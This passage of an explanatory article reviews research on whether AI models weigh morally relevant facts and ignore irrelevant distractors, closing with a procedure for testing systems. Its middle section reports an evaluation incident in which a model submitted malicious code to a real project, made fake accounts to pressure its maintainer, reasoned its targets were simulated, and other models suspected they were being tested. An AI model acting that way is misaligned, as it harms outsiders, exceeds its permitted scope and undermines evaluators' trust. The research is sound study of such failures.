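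The decline is also hard to attribute to the clutter. The new cases were different stories rather than the published ones with detail added, and the published ones may have been in the models' training data. The judges mostly lived in North America for the first experiment and in Britain for the second. All six models have since been superseded, so the results are better evidence about how to design a test than about what models can do now.

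Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's 2026 survey of 69 papers on such tests, *Beyond Verdicts*, also argues for testing systems on unfiltered information rather than curated cases. It recommends judging whether answers are reasonable and consistent, since moral questions often have no agreed answer.

### Picnics and bad smells

A more direct approach keeps the case the same and adds something irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

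The researchers collected 60 distractors: 30 short stories and 30 pictures. Each set had ten pleasant items (such as a picnic), ten neutral ones (such as someone getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant ones (such as a foul smell). They placed these ahead of moral questions from three existing collections and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

Shaw and colleagues report both the net change and the average size of the changes. If a story makes a model 20 points more likely to help in half the cases and 20 points less likely in the other half, the net change is zero but the average size is 20 points. On dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the average size ranged from 10 to 21 points across models.

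Unpleasant stories had the most consistent effects. On questions with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama 3.2 3B became 30 points less likely on average to choose the right action after an unpleasant story. But no model did more than 9 points worse after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, so most of Llama's decline came from having a story at all. The mood of the story mattered much more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. After an unpleasant story, it was 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

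Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and for Gemma and Llama it made the effect larger. Extra reasoning didn't help Qwen3 4B much either. In one case, it reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have affected the user's decision by putting them in a bad mood. That is a sensible way to predict what someone might do, but it isn't relevant to what they should do.

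In the questions about other people's behaviour, the researchers put the story in the system prompt, the hidden instructions where a developer normally puts information the model should take into account. A model that looks for a connection may therefore be following the same convention that leads people to assume a storyteller mentions things for a reason. The error still matters, because real documents and emails are full of details that nobody included for a reason.

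Three of the four models in the text experiments were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, consistently showed smaller effects. Shaw and colleagues say it isn't clear how far their results apply to larger models.

### A thousand cases with and without noise

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Four of its five authors had also worked on *Discerning What Matters*. The new paper's test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover different moral concerns and social settings.

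In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its elderly members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead. Her father says the tradition keeps the family close, while she thinks it pushes the same women into unpaid work. The noisy version adds ticking clocks, creaking chairs and someone tapping a spoon on a glass. Other versions put an unrelated chat or one of Shaw and colleagues' stories before the case.

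Eight models from early 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each version. To compare the lists without a human or another model as judge, the researchers used an embedding model, the same tool that memory systems use to find notes related to a request. The similarity of list $A$ to list $B$ is

$\text{sim}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b)$

The program finds the closest match in $B$ for each feature in $A$ and averages the scores. It then does the same from $B$ to $A$, because it can detect that a feature is missing from one list only by starting from the other.

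Average similarity between the lists with and without noise ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Under every kind of noise, every model stayed well above its own score for unrelated cases. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about that level in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

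Noise did change the *number* of features the models listed, in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise type. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, for example by splitting one consideration into two. They acknowledge that some of these changes could be real moral differences that the measure is too coarse to detect.

For example, suppose a model lists ten features of the Patel case. With noise, it repeats nine of them, each with a similarity of 0.86, but omits that women do most of the unpaid work, and the closest match for that feature scores only 0.60. The average is $(9 \times 0.86 + 0.60)/10 = 0.83$, which is still far above the score for unrelated cases. The score barely drops even though the model has omitted what may be Anika's best argument.

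Unrelated cases are also a weak baseline. A stricter one would be the similarity between two sets of answers to the same clean case. If that similarity were also 0.86, the noise would have had no measurable effect, but if it were 0.95, the noise would have had some effect.

Kilov and colleagues warn that stability doesn't prove correctness. A model that overlooks the women's unpaid work in both versions is perfectly stable. They add that a model that gives the same stock answer to every case, such as "fairness, harm and duty", would score as perfectly invariant, like the sorter that recommends everyone. Their comparison with unrelated cases helps to detect this, because a stock answer would score just as high on those cases, leaving no gap between the two scores. The gap is still a crude test of sensitivity, because unrelated cases differ in everything, and a model that can tell them apart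 may miss a change in one important fact.

### Why the studies disagree

MORPH-1K reused Shaw and colleagues' stories and the kind of irrelevant detail in *Discerning What Matters*, so the type of irrelevant detail probably isn't the main reason the studies reached different conclusions. The studies differ more in other ways.

| | Models | What the researchers measured | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
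| *Discerning What Matters* | six from 2024 and early 2025 | which answer people thought named the features better | doing worse than lay respondents |
| Shaw and colleagues | mostly small ones, plus GPT-4.1 | the probability of each verdict | a significant shift |
| MORPH-1K | eight from early 2026, with extended reasoning | the similarity of two lists of features | lists no more alike than those for unrelated cases |

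Suppose an unpleasant story lowers the probability that a model will help an accident victim from 95% to 80%. Shaw and colleagues would measure this as a 15-point shift. But the model's most likely answer is still to help, and if someone asked it to list the relevant features, it might give almost the same list as before, in which case it would easily pass MORPH-1K.

The findings can therefore all be true. A model may name the same features with and without noise but weigh them differently, and so reach a different verdict. Asking the MORPH-1K models for verdicts on Shaw and colleagues' questions would help show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from an easier test. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a report from the research group behind two of the three studies, says more generally that tests produce different conclusions about models because they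 define moral competence differently.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

A model that names a relevant fact when asked may still ignore it while working. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

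In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). While it worked, the model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. That raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

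Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used what amounts to a sensitivity test for this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program imitated the internet, so that the model could do no harm. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was within the scope of the test.

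After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, the additions made no difference to how often it attacked, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16.

The researchers also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, far fewer than before. The instruction evidently influenced its behaviour much more than the facts that made the instruction necessary. Relying on such instructions would bring back Midas's problem of having to think of every exception.

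Mythos 5 also treated irrelevant facts as relevant. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent. But people who use coding assistants also keep such files, so the file is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task.

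Other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three of the seven models. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs. A direct question about harm draws the model's attention to the relevant fact, much as a direct question did with the requests to carry water in a slotted spoon, but nothing draws attention to it in the middle of a task.

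The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Despite their identical scores, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 differed in their reasoning. Opus 5.5 mainly held back because it considered the attack harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This difference illustrates Haas and colleagues' distinction between performance and competence, and suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier.

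Several things make these results less certain. The follow-up experiments really were simulated, and a model that suspects this may have less reason to hold back. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. Newer Claude models often suspected that the scenarios were alignment tests, so their restraint may not carry over to ordinary work. The evidence about why the models acted as they did comes from their written reasoning, which may not reflect the actual causes. All of the evidence comes from hacking exercises, where a simulated target is more plausible than in most jobs.

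### Who labels the facts

Someone has to decide which facts are relevant before running an invariance or sensitivity test. That was easy in AISI's case, since almost everyone would agree that it matters whether the target of an attack is a real person. Where relevance is less obvious, the result can depend on which facts were labeled relevant.

Suppose a hospital tests a kidney allocation system by changing whether a patient has children. If the system then changes its ranking, it fails if the testers consider dependents irrelevant and passes if they consider them relevant. The public disagrees about which view is right.

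Shaw and colleagues removed emotionally extreme stories by hand, such as one about a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. They describe moral irrelevance as "highly subjective and contextual" and say they can't guarantee it for every purpose. For MORPH-1K, GPT-5.4 wrote the irrelevant details. A program then checked that the new version had a lower proportion of moral vocabulary, and two experts who reviewed 30 cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

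But the noisy version of the Patel case adds that Anika "works as a nurse", which could easily be relevant. The story is about who should care for elderly relatives, and her father might think that a nurse ought to do more of the caring. She might answer that she already does it all day, or that she is the best judge of what an agency can provide. A model that listed her job as morally relevant would probably lower its similarity score by doing so. Checking for moral vocabulary can't catch this problem, because her job can matter morally to this family even though "nurse" isn't a moral word.

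*Discerning What Matters* had no list of correct features, so the people who judged the answers decided which features were relevant. This avoids relying on one researcher's labels, but makes the result depend on who the judges are and how persuasively each answer is written.

A tester can limit the problem by leaving facts out of the score when people disagree about whether they are relevant. For a fact such as having children, the tester can instead report how much it changes the system's ranking, which people on both sides of the dispute need to know.

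### A procedure for testing a system

Someone who wants to test a system, such as the hospital's CV sorter, could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the decision, the goal, and whose goal it is. The sorter has to choose whom to interview for a nursing job, and the goal is safe care for patients, which is the hospital's goal as well as the patients' own.
2. Before looking at any of the system's answers, ask people who know the work and people whom the decision affects to sort facts into relevant, irrelevant and disputed. Nurses, managers and past applicants might agree about the licence and disagree about a long break from work.
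3. Collect real cases and leave the clutter in. Tidy examples make the task too easy.
4. Make two altered copies of each case. Change one irrelevant fact in one copy and one relevant fact in the other, and write down what the system should do with each. Keep the copies about the same length, because extra text can have an effect of its own. Look for stand-ins too, such as a career break that reveals an illness.
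5. Run the original several times to see how much the answers vary by themselves, then run each copy as often. Suppose the recommendation changes in 4% of repeats, in 6% of runs with an irrelevant change, and in the right direction in 70% of runs with a relevant change. The sorter then ignores what it should fairly well, but often misses what it shouldn't.
6. Use enough cases. If none of 30 copies with an irrelevant change produces a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, since $0.9^{30}$ is about 4%. With 100 copies and no failures, it is unlikely to be above 3%.
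7. Test what the system does as well as what it says. If it can send emails or reject applicants by itself, let it do the whole job in a sealed copy of the real setting, with no connection to real people. In a separate conversation, ask it whether the changed fact matters, and compare the answer with what it did.
8. Make altered copies for the disputed facts too, and publish how far each one moves the system, without a pass mark. Show the failures to the people who sorted the facts, since some will turn out to be mistakes in the labels. Repeat the test whenever the system or its purpose changes.
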